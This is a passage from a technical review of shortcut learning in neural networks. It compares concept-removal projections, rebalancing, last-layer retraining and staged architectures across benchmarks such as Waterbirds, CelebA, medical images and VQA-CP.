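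The proofs assume a frozen representation and a margin-maximising loss, and the experiments relax these assumptions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that any removal method based on probes has the same weakness. They advise running the clean-classifier test on every new method, since a method that damages a network with no shortcut can't be trusted on one that has a shortcut.

### How much of the core feature survives

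The loss from a projection depends on the angle between two directions. Let u be a unit vector for the core feature and v a unit vector for the direction to be removed, with cosine u·v = ρ. Orthogonal removal uses P = I − vvᵀ, which gives

Pu = u − ρv, ‖Pu‖² = 1 − ρ²

An oblique projection can keep u whole and still remove v:

P = u(u − ρv)ᵀ / (1 − ρ²)

Substituting confirms that Pu = u and Pv = 0. The drawback is that P can lengthen other vectors by a factor of up to 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is its norm. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that no linear map with the same two properties has a smaller norm.

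| Cosine ρ | Squared length of core direction left by orthogonal removal | Norm of oblique projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | impossible |

At ρ = 0.95, the oblique projection can multiply the variance of noise in the worst direction by about ten. Allowing some distortion of u reduces this amplification, but Samanta and colleagues' bound implies that a map which removes v completely and amplifies nothing must move u by at least 69% of its length at this value of ρ.

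The angle can be small for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The network may encode the two features in overlapping directions, and an oblique projection then helps if u is known. Or the true directions may be at right angles, but the probe's estimate of v is tilted towards u, as in the example with faint backgrounds. In that example, the diagonal has a cosine of 0.71 with the bird axis, so removing it leaves half the squared length of the core direction. The remedy here is a better estimate of v, because an oblique projection would preserve the bird but remove the wrong direction, leaving some of the background.

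### Estimating the two subspaces together

Holstege and colleagues designed *joint subspace estimation*, or JSE, to get that better estimate. INLP looks only at the shortcut labels. JSE fits two logistic regressions at once, one for the shortcut and one for the task, and forces their weight vectors to be at right angles:

minimise loss(shortcut; w_sp) + loss(task; w_mt), subject to w_sp·w_mt = 0

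In the example with faint backgrounds, tilting the background vector towards the bird axis now tilts the bird vector away from it. At 45 degrees, the bird vector gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1) the same score, so it can't classify the common images. The task loss therefore pushes both vectors back towards the axes.

A single pair of vectors may still be mixed if each feature spans several directions, so JSE uses two nested loops:

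1. Fit the pair of vectors. If the task vector passes the tests described below, project it out and fit again.
2. When no further task vector passes, keep the latest shortcut vector. It is now at right angles to every task direction found so far.
3. If that shortcut vector passes the tests too, remove it from the original representation, restore the task directions and start again from step 1.
4. Stop when no shortcut vector passes. Then train a final layer on the representation without the shortcut directions.

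A shortcut vector has to pass two statistical tests. It must predict the shortcut better than always guessing the most common value does, and better than it predicts the task. A task vector must pass the same tests with the roles swapped. All the tests compare cross-entropy losses averaged over the four combinations of task and shortcut values. INLP already used a version of the first test. The second is new and is meant to stop the procedure from deleting a direction that mainly encodes the task.

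The next table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on data in which task and shortcut agreed for 90% of examples, then tested on data in which the two were uncorrelated. Each figure is an average of five runs. For CelebA, the task was hair colour and the shortcut was sex. For MultiNLI, the task was again to detect contradiction, and Holstege and colleagues used two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence as the shortcut.

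| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds, JSE did as well as on uncorrelated data (87.6%), and all four groups scored between 88% and 92%. On CelebA, it lost about six points compared with uncorrelated data, while the other methods lost more than 20.

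MultiNLI is the exception. JSE and LEACE both averaged about 80% accuracy on it, but JSE did worst on the rare groups, so it had removed too little of the shortcut. LEACE had removed too much, since it did worst on the common groups. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap in BERT's representation, which would violate the assumption that they are at right angles.

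The experiments tested only a small departure from JSE's assumption that the shortcut and core directions are orthogonal. In artificial data with the two directions 75 degrees apart, JSE removed a little of the core feature and left a little of the shortcut, but still beat the other methods. The cosine at 75 degrees is only 0.26, so removing the true shortcut direction by orthogonal projection still leaves 93% of the core direction's squared length. The result is therefore little evidence of how JSE performs when the features overlap strongly.

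On the artificial data, JSE improved with more training examples because chance patterns had less influence on the two vectors. INLP got worse because the larger sample helped its probes detect that the core feature predicts the shortcut. With a correlation of 0.8 between the features and 2,000 training examples, worst-group accuracy was 81.4% for JSE, 76.0% for ordinary training and 48.6% for INLP.

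JSE also passed a version of Kumar and colleagues' test. Holstege and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI examples without the exclamation marks, then erased the marks from its representation. JSE left accuracy unchanged, while the other methods lowered it, with larger drops as the correlation in the data used for erasure increased.

### Projections with the same null space

JSE keeps the core feature by giving up linear guardedness. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to have both. Their method, SPLICE, adds a second condition to the one from LEACE, where y is the task label:

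PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

The edited representation has no covariance with the shortcut and exactly its original covariance with the task. Among all matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE picks the one that moves the data least:

P = W⁺ V(UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀ W

W is again the whitening matrix. After whitening, the columns of U span all directions orthogonal to the shortcut covariance. The columns of V span the task covariance and the directions orthogonal to both covariances. A solution exists only if the shortcut and task covariances point in different directions.

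The same paper proves that this extra condition often makes no difference. If one refits the final layer without regularisation and the loss has a unique minimum, any two projections with the same null space lead to identical predictions. A linear layer with weights θ on top of a projection P computes the score θᵀPx. Varying θ gives exactly the linear functions of x that are zero on the null space of P. Two projections with the same null space therefore allow the same set of functions, so minimising the loss gives the same function for both.

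In the square with a correlation of 0.9, LEACE turns each image into

(b − 0.9s) · (1, 0)

and SPLICE turns it into

(b − 0.9s)/0.19 · (1, 0.9)

Both contain only the number b − 0.9s. A refitted layer can rescale that number by any factor, so SPLICE has the same weakness as LEACE on correlated data. The common groups remain 19 times closer to the decision boundary than the rare ones.

In the example, correlation in the data also makes the two features harder to separate. The bird and background axes are at right angles, but the two covariance vectors, (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.994. An oblique projection that keeps one and removes the other has a norm of 9.5.

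The choice between such projections still matters in two situations:

- **The final layer has a penalty on large weights.** To produce the same score in the square, the layer needs weights about seven times larger after LEACE than after SPLICE, so the penalty holds it back more.
- **Nobody refits the final layer.** The old weights then meet representations that have moved to different places, and the scores differ. This is the usual situation with large language models, where retraining the last layer is expensive.

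Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters expected SPLICE to do better in these situations, and they report gains over LEACE-style methods on a profession-prediction benchmark and a test of gender stereotypes. Their theory doesn't suggest that SPLICE should protect a refitted classifier on data like Waterbirds.

### Suppressed features that are still encoded

Further training offers another way to get rid of an unwanted feature, by penalising a network until it stops responding to that feature. Samanta and colleagues studied what happens to the feature inside the network. They used small autoencoders in which they could trace every feature exactly. Each input has 16 features, and each feature is present 10% of the time. The encoder squeezes them into four numbers, and the decoder tries to reconstruct all 16. The output for feature B is

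ReLU(u_B·h + b_B)

where h is the four-number representation and b_B is a bias. ReLU turns any negative value into zero.

In the main experiment, features A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions (ρ = −1), so no linear edit could remove one and keep the other. Erasing B with LEACE raised the reconstruction error for A from 0.020 to 0.044. Samanta and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder with a penalty on B's output. The error for A stayed at 0.020, and the output for B fell almost to zero.

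They measured how well that output detected B as the probability that an input with B scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Suppression lowered this score from 0.853 to 0.504. Restoring a single number, the original bias b_B, raised it to 0.820. The training had pushed the signal for B below zero, where ReLU sets it to zero, and the old bias raised it above zero again. The recovery was partial. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1.2% of inputs without B, the restored output detected 37% of the inputs with it.

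A bigger output alone isn't evidence of recovery. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also made the output for B respond again, but more strongly to A than to B, and the detection score was 0.159, far worse than guessing.

How much of the lost score a change of bias can recover depends on the architecture. With an extra trainable layer between encoder and output, restoring the bias gave a score of only 0.538. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression made the output about 20 times smaller but left the score at 0.851, so there was nothing to recover. In 30 networks that had learned their own encoders, the score fell from 0.795 to 0.540, and restoring the old bias raised it to 0.658.

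When the encoder could also change during suppression, the network came much closer to deleting B. The length of B's vector in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.002, restoring the bias had no effect, and a linear probe scored 0.511. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, but adding a small amount of noise to the representation reduced its score to 0.502. The linear probe alone would have wrongly suggested that B was gone, when it was still present but too weak to detect once noise was added.

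Most of this fading came from the outputs that nobody had penalised. Samanta and colleagues took the suppressed networks, unfroze the encoder and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's vector shrank to almost nothing. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, its length didn't change, and when they trained only B's own output, it fell just to 0.176. Their explanation is that B interferes with the reconstruction of the other features. If v is B's vector in the encoder, the average error on the other n − 1 outputs, scaled by 1/n, is

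L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where σ² is the variance of B and H measures how strongly the other outputs react to each direction. Any part of v that those outputs can detect adds to their error, so training shrinks it.

This formula requires B to be statistically independent of the other features, but a shortcut is by definition correlated with the task. Samanta and colleagues point out that when features are correlated, training the other outputs can favor keeping part of B. Continued training on the original data could therefore preserve or even strengthen a suppressed shortcut, whereas it would gradually remove an irrelevant feature. Their experiments cover only independent features in very small networks, so this possibility remains untested.

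## Does a separated representation make a classifier rely less on the shortcut?

A classifier usually relies less on the shortcut when the shortcut has its own subspace, but rebalancing the training data helps about as much, even though it leaves much of the shortcut in the representation. Müller and Berens made the most direct comparison, testing each method on data where the shortcut no longer worked.

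Müller and Berens used three kinds of image, each with one labelled shortcut. For handwritten digits, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the shortcut was line thickness. For chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. For retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen (small deposits under the retina) and the shortcut was a filter they applied to imitate scanner noise. Task and shortcut labels matched in 95% of training images.

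Each network was then evaluated on three test sets. The original set came with the dataset. In the balanced set, task and shortcut were uncorrelated. In the inverted set, 95% of images had the combinations of task and shortcut that were rare in training. The measure was AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, and is 50% for random guessing.

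The table shows the results for chest X-rays. The last column gives a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy at predicting the patient's sex from the task block or, in the adversarial versions, from the shared vector.

| Method | Original | Balanced | Inverted | Sex read from task block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79% | 79% | 46% | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 88% | 88% | 84% | 67% |
| Distance correlation | 79% | 79% | 49% | 76% |
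| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 88% | 88% | 85% | 54% |
| Mutual information (MINE) | 88% | 88% | 85% | 52% |
| MINE + rebalancing | 86% | 86% | 84% | 50% |
| MMD | 74% | 74% | 49% | 82% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 82% | 82% | 77% | 60% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 83% | 64% | 69% |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 85% | 85% | 72% | 61% |

Ordinary training scored 46% on the inverted X-rays, slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing alone raised the score to 84%. The best penalties reached 85%, but scores varied by three to five points between training runs, so the extra point means little. Without rebalancing, distance correlation barely improved on ordinary training, and MINE was the only penalty that matched rebalancing.

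### Rebalancing leaves the shortcut readable

The other two datasets show even more clearly that a network can encode a shortcut without using it.

| Method | Digits: inverted AUROC | Digits: thickness read from task block | Retina: inverted AUROC | Retina: filter read from task block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 80% | 74% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% | 80% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 64% | 88% | 77% |
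| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98% | 52% | 98% | 55% |
| MINE | 98% | 48% | 97% | 53% |
| MINE + rebalancing | 97% | 52% | 97% | 54% |
| MMD | 91% | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97% | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 96% | 59% | 93% | 76% |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 96% | 55% | 92% | 65% |

On the digits, rebalancing raised the inverted score from 88% to 97%, while line thickness became slightly easier to read from the task block. Adding MMD made thickness almost always readable, but the inverted score was still 97%.

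This is possible because the task block has two coordinates, which the final layer combines into one score that changes along only one direction. The shortcut can vary along the perpendicular direction without affecting the prediction, but a nearest-neighbour classifier uses both directions and detects it. When Müller and Berens combined distance correlation with rebalancing, the task block often collapsed almost to a line, which leaves little room for a shortcut that the final layer ignores.

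Removing the unused information made a clear difference only on the retinal scans, where adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the inverted score from 90% to 98%. The standard deviation across the five training runs also fell from 9 points to almost zero. Perhaps the final layer sometimes gives the shortcut some weight when the representation it is trained on still contains it. But the original retinal test set has only 500 scans from 225 patients, so this is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that combining the two methods works better than rebalancing alone.

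Rebalancing is also fast. On the X-rays, the rebalanced network converged in 2 minutes, compared with 6 for ordinary training and 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing. On the retinal scans, rebalancing took 6 minutes, ordinary training 5, distance correlation with rebalancing 10, and MINE 76. Rebalancing and the penalties both need a shortcut label for every training image.

### Stronger correlations and a missing test

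Müller and Berens also varied how often a positive shortcut label came with a positive task label in training, and tested each network on the inverted set. On the digits, no method improved much on ordinary training until this rate exceeded 85%. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points, while distance correlation and MMD without rebalancing gained about 10. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods helped at 70% to 85%, but above 90%, where a remedy matters most, adversarial training without rebalancing became less effective.

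Correlations this strong occur in practice. Müller and Berens cite *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021), which studied a widely used collection of chest X-rays. Almost all of the collection's positive cases came from one source, and the negative cases came from other hospitals and periods.

None of the three test sets keeps the 95% correlation of the training data. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the loss of information that, from Proposition 3.1, we would expect in independent blocks when the labels are correlated. In the face experiments by Funke and colleagues, this loss appeared as extra errors in the common groups. Those groups make up only 5% of the inverted set. They make up half of the balanced set, but gains in the rare groups can offset their losses in a single score for the whole set.

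MINE may have avoided much of the harm because its blocks were not really independent. On the X-rays, the task block predicted disease with 80% accuracy and the shortcut block predicted sex with 90% accuracy, while neither block revealed the other's label. If each label's two values are equally common, these accuracies correspond to correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 between prediction and label. The labels themselves have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, so if the two blocks make unrelated errors, their predictions there would have a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.43. The penalty seems to have kept each label out of the wrong block without achieving the independence it was designed to enforce.

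The benchmark's networks also compress each image to an unusually small representation of four numbers, two per block, and none was pretrained. A representation with thousands of coordinates has far more unused directions in which a shortcut could remain.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network can encode a shortcut without using it, it may also encode the core feature without using it enough. Kirichenko and colleagues built a remedy on this idea, which they call deep feature reweighting:

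1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the original data.
2. Discard its final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out data with group labels, keep every image from the smallest group, and sample the same number from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the frozen representations, with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights so that it can ignore irrelevant features.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

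The next table compares this with *group DRO*, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the groups where it is highest. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy with the groups weighted as in the training data. In the CivilComments dataset, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic group such as women or Muslims.

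| Dataset | Ordinary training | Retrained last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as group DRO on three datasets and somewhat worse on MultiNLI. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, while retraining needs them only for the held-out data. But retraining fits the classifier to that held-out data, which group DRO uses only to choose settings. When the training correlation still holds, giving up the shortcut lowers the average by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA and about five on CivilComments. The medical benchmark lacks this comparison.

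Retraining can work only if the representation contains the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a hard case by stacking two pictures in one image. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was easy to learn and served as the shortcut. The bottom half was the core feature, which determined the label and was harder to learn. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks got 0% accuracy on the worst group. A logistic regression on the representation could still predict the core feature with high accuracy when the bottom half was a handwritten 7 or 9, or a coat or a dress, but not when it was a small photograph of a car or a truck. When the halves agreed in only 99% of training images, the core feature could be predicted for all three kinds of picture. These networks were not pretrained, so pretraining can't explain why they had learned it.

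Another limit is that a new last layer can change the balance between existing features but can't supply shape features that are missing or weak. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. When an image had the shape of one class and the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on pictures whose texture had been replaced. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

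### Better features, or better weights?

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to compare the features learned by different training methods. If a method designed to resist shortcuts teaches a network better core features, that network should still do better after every network's last layer is retrained in the same way. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. After retraining, it was 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points, so the benefit of these methods came mainly from how the last layer weighted the features.

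Pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on Waterbirds, and fitted only a new last layer. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the network was first trained on Waterbirds. A larger network with more pretraining scored 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it, probably because its pretraining data included many of the same kinds of bird. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of whether a method learns good features.

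That conclusion affects much of the evidence on separation, because many methods report Waterbirds results with pretrained networks. SITAR's 87.3%, for example, is slightly below the score of a new last layer on a pretrained network that was never trained on Waterbirds. The comparison isn't quite fair to SITAR, which needed group labels only to choose its final model. But its score is weak evidence that it improved the separation of bird and background, because a linear classifier could already tell the birds apart in the pretrained representation.

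Training on the target data improved the features more on the other image datasets, which included satellite images and X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. Retraining the last layer usually helped on other datasets, but on the X-rays the new layer was often no better than the original, which suggests that the original already weighted the features well.

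### Why the new layer works, and where it fails

Retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the held-out data have the same imbalance as the training data, which is hard to explain if retraining works by correcting that imbalance. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that their first suspected explanation, *neural collapse*, didn't seem to occur within the usual length of training on four standard datasets. In neural collapse, the representations of training images shrink towards the average of their class. Their idea was that the majority groups would dominate these averages and bias the original last layer, whereas held-out images would not have collapsed.

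Better balance explained the gains. When the groups had the same proportions in the held-out data as in training, retraining didn't improve on ordinary training. When the proportions were more even, worst-group accuracy rose sharply. Two methods that seem to need no group labels also turn out to balance the groups indirectly. One equalises the classes. The other, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

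β_y · exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gives to the right answer, β_y corrects for the size of the class, and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 4, a waterbird on land with p = 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as a waterbird on water with p = 0.99. The weights therefore favour the rare groups without anyone having to label them.

In an apparent counterexample, *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that retraining on the original training data with a heavy penalty on the sum of absolute weights improved robustness considerably. Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty, which may explain the difference. In networks where core neurons could be distinguished from shortcut neurons, *Complexity Matters* also found that retraining substantially reduced the weights on the shortcut neurons relative to those on the core neurons. This is the expected mechanism,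 although balanced data may not be the only way to trigger it.

A new last layer doesn't necessarily remove all reliance on the shortcut. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured how much remains by replacing parts of an image. They again used stacked pictures, with a handwritten digit as the shortcut and a small photograph as the core feature. Let E_core be the change in the network's output when the photograph is exchanged for another, and E_spu the change when the digit is exchanged. The core feature's share of the effect is

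E_core / (E_core + E_spu)

averaged over images.

| Network | Core share of effect on prediction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| New last layer | 81.6% |
| Extra fully connected layer as well | 83.0% |
| Last convolutional layer retrained as well | 85.7% |
| Attention pooling and new last layer | 95.2% |
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6% |

Chew and Wang attribute the remaining reliance to *global average pooling*, a step that reduces each of the network's feature maps to its average over the whole image. In their networks, the same map often responded to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another, so its average mixed the two. They replaced the uniform average with a weighted one:

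h[j] = Σ a[j, position] · A[j, position]

A[j, position] is the activity of map j at a given position. A small attention module computes the weights a from each image, so it can ignore the region with the shortcut wherever it appears. Chew and Wang trained only this module and the last layer, on a small balanced dataset.

A linear layer can separate the core and shortcut features even when every coordinate mixes them. For example, if one coordinate is core + shortcut and another is core − shortcut, their sum contains only the core feature. The better evidence for Chew and Wang's explanation is that changing the pooling raised the core share almost to the level of a network trained without the correlation. Their remedy probably depends on the shortcut occupying its own part of the image, so it should suit a metal token in the corner of an X-ray better than the patient's sex or a filter that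 alters the whole scan.

Changing the last layer can't help if ordinary training has failed to learn a noisy core feature. *Freeze then Train* therefore first extracts the most prominent features of the images without using the labels, and freezes them so later training can't overwrite them. It then learns further features from the labels and retrains the last layer for the new conditions.

### Do separation scores predict generalisation?

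If separation makes classifiers robust, representations that score higher on separation should work better under new conditions. Studies of autoencoders from 2021 had mixed results. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2021), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, trained autoencoders on images of a simulated robot arm and then trained small predictors on their representations. Better-separated representations led to better predictions on objects the predictor had not been trained on, when the encoder had been trained on similar images. Separation mattered much less when the images were also unlike the encoder's training data.

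In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) withheld certain combinations of factors from training, such as a particular shape in a particular position, and tested whether autoencoders could reconstruct them. The models managed only the easier combinations, however well they separated the factors. Supplying the decoder with perfectly separated factors didn't help either. So a separated representation can help a later predictor when the inputs are familiar, but it doesn't ensure that the network itself can process an unfamiliar combination. A similar case for shortcuts is a waterbird on land when the training set contains none.

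A study of robots reports a more positive result with a different score. *World action models* control a robot with a network that began as an image or video generator, and they learn to predict both future scenes and the robot's actions. In *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026) asked whether they could use the generator alone, before any robot training, to predict how robust such a model would be.

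Their score is called *nuisance orthogonality*. They take 40 clean images of robot scenes and find the subspace of the generator's representation in which these scenes differ from one another. They then change something that shouldn't affect the robot's actions, such as the lighting, and record how far the representation moves. If h(x) is the representation of the clean image, h(Tx) that of the altered one, and P the projection onto the subspace, the score is

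d = h(Tx) − h(x)

q = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²

averaged over images and layers. If the scenes differed only along the horizontal axis of a plane, a change of lighting that moved points straight up would score 1, and one that moved them diagonally at 45 degrees would score 0.5. A high score means that the unwanted change mostly uses directions that the network doesn't need for telling scenes apart, so later training should find it easier to ignore.

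Chun and colleagues compared nine generators, four of which they turned into robot controllers to test the idea. They tested the controllers in simulation while changing the camera angle, background, lighting and image noise. The controller made from the generator with the lowest average score, Wan2.2 (0.594), succeeded in 46.5% of attempts, while the one made from the highest-scoring generator, FLUX.2 (0.799), succeeded in 89.0%. The correlation between average score and average success rate across all nine is 0.91. Without those two extremes it is 0.76, and for lighting alone it is only about 0.48. A version of FLUX.2 with no pretraining had a fairly high score for lighting (0.778) but the lowest success rate under changed lighting (71.4%).

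Chun and colleagues also compared two of the networks before and after robot training. In the controller built on FLUX.2, the useful variance (between clean scenes) grew 13.4-fold, while the effects of unwanted changes grew only 2.5- to 2.7-fold, so the unwanted effects shrank relative to the useful variance. In the controller built on Wan2.2, the useful variance grew 4.4-fold and the unwanted effects grew 3.2- to 5.6-fold, so the unwanted effects shrank little or not at all in relative terms.

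These results are observational, and the nine generators differ in architecture, pretraining data and size, any of which could affect both the score and the success rate. The experiments also don't involve a shortcut in the strict sense. In the robot's training data, lighting didn't predict the correct action, so the controllers had to ignore an unfamiliar change, which is easier than learning to stop relying on a feature that had predicted the right answer 95% of the time.

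### More than one shortcut

Real data often contain several shortcuts, and suppressing one can make a model rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) showed this with pictures of cars. The task was to distinguish city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object in the scene usually matched the label. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue tended to increase reliance on the other. When a network already predicts well from the background, also using the second object barely lowers its training loss, but if it can't use the background, the second object lowers the loss much more. The medical benchmark can't reveal such a switch because it controls only one shortcut. Müller and Berens warn that it may happen in X-rays, where labels printed on the image, side markers and border patterns can all indicate the hospital.

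Rebalancing becomes much harder with each additional shortcut. Suppose a dataset the size of Waterbirds had two shortcuts, each matching the label in 95% of images and failing independently of the other. Both shortcuts would then be wrong in only 0.25% of images, or about 12 of 4,795. To balance the groups, training would have to weight each of these images 361 times as heavily as an image where both shortcuts are right. The network could easily memorise a dozen images without learning the core feature.

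A model can instead give each known shortcut its own block. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) do this in *MIMM-X*, which penalises the mutual information between the task features and several shortcuts in medical images. Someone still has to identify and label each shortcut. An unlabelled shortcut can stay in the task block, and the classifier may rely on it more as it relies less on the others.

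If a person specifies which features a classifier may use, nobody needs a complete list of shortcuts. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors* (Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues, 2022) splits the representation into separate blocks for shape, colour, texture, lightness and background. The network learns these factors from an extra, easily generated dataset in which all five vary independently, and each factor's classifier receives only that factor's block. The classifier for the real task, such as naming a fruit, receives only the blocks that a person has assigned to it, in this case shape. This excludes colour, texture and background even if nobody has noticed that they predict the label.

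The extra data also allow a network to learn from a training set with no exceptions to the shortcut. In one experiment, every kind of fruit appeared in a single colour during training and in other colours at test time. The network could not learn from the fruit images alone whether shape or colour defined a fruit, but it learned from the generated images to tell the two apart, and the assignment specified which one to use. Saranrittichai and colleagues report that the extra dataset consistently improved recognition of new combinations, including in recoloured photographs of fruit and photographs of clothing.

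Colour may still leak into the shape block, because training on the fruit images also updates the encoder and rewards it for putting colour there. Saranrittichai and colleagues tried two countermeasures. One stops the fruit images from updating the encoder, which keeps their bias out of the blocks but can lower accuracy on the fruit. The other trains small adversarial networks to predict each factor from the wrong blocks and trains the encoder to make them fail, but this enforces independence only on the generated images. The method also needs the right assignment, since a poor choice of factors can lead to poor accuracy. When the training data contain some exceptions, the network can learn the assignment itself, with penalties for using many factors and for using the same factor for both the object and its colour.

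## Does splitting a task into stages keep the shortcut out?

Splitting a task into stages keeps a shortcut out if the last stage receives only an intermediate output that doesn't contain the shortcut. One network, g, turns the input x into the intermediate output m = g(x), and another, f, turns m into the answer f(m). If g reduces a photograph of a bird to a description of its beak and feet, f can't use the lake behind the bird, however well the lake predicted the label in training.

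This works under two conditions. The product must be sufficient for the task, meaning that it contains everything about the core feature that f needs. It must also carry nothing else. If c is the content that the product is meant to carry and s is the shortcut, this second requirement is

I(m; s | c) = 0

If m is independent of the shortcut among inputs with the same c, so is the answer f(m), because f(m) can't contain more information than m does. The requirement holds c fixed because when bird and background are correlated, even a perfect description of the bird predicts the background. Funke and colleagues held a label fixed for the same reason.

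A stage that removes the shortcut can also remove information the task needs. An outline of the bird leaves out the lake, but it also loses the colour of the plumage, which may be needed to identify the species. A rectangular crop around the bird keeps the colour but also includes some of the water.

### Answering questions about pictures

A visual question answering system receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color is the dog?" In the early datasets, many kinds of question had a usual answer, so a model could do well by answering "white" to questions about color and "2" to questions that begin with "how many". The shortcut feature is the question's opening phrase.

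Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built a test in which this shortcut fails. The test is called VQA-CP, for visual question answering under changing priors, and has two versions, each made from an older dataset. They grouped questions with the same opening phrase and the same answer, then assigned each whole group to either training or test. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. They also made sure nearly all the words in the test questions appeared in training, so that a model wouldn't fail because a word was new. The Stacked Attention Network (SAN), a widely used model at the time, scored 55.9% on the first of the older datasets and 26.9% on its VQA-CP version.

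Agrawal and colleagues then rebuilt SAN as a staged system, GVQA, which separates recognising what is in the picture from working out what kind of answer the question calls for:

1. A classifier decides whether the question is a yes/no question.
2. A visual concept classifier finds the relevant part of the picture and scores about 2,000 concepts, such as "bus" and "red". It receives the question without its opening phrase, so "What color is the bus?" becomes "bus".
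3. If the question isn't a yes/no question, another network reads all of it, but not the picture, and predicts which of 50 clusters the answer belongs to, such as colours. A final network combines the cluster with the concept scores and picks an answer.
4. If it is a yes/no question, a fixed grammatical rule extracts the concept to check, such as "green" from "Is the cone green?" A final network compares that concept with the scores and answers yes or no.

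| Test set | Model | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v1 | SAN | 26.9% | 35.3% | 11.3% | 24.7% |
| VQA-CP v1 | GVQA | 39.2% | 64.7% | 11.9% | 24.9% |
| VQA-CP v2 | SAN | 25.0% | 38.4% | 11.1% | 21.7% |
| VQA-CP v2 | GVQA | 31.3% | 58.0% | 13.7% | 22.1% |

Almost all of the gain is on yes/no questions, probably because the network that answers them never receives the opening phrase. It therefore can't learn that questions starting with "is there a" usually had the answer "no" in training. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the grammatical rule with a trained network that read the whole question, yes/no accuracy fell from 64.7% to 36.0%, about the same as SAN's.

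For the other questions, the shortcut could still affect the answer. The final network is told that the answer should be a colour and is trained on answers in which white is common, so it can still be biased towards white when the picture is unclear. The intermediate product was also far from sufficient. The predicted cluster was right for only 54% of questions on the first version of VQA-CP, and the concept classifiers had an average F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.53.

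Robustness depended more on which inputs each stage received than on whether a person could read what passed between the stages. The overall score on the first version rose from 39.2% to 41.0% without the loss that trained the visual stage to predict the named concepts, but fell to 33.6% when the visual stage received the full question.

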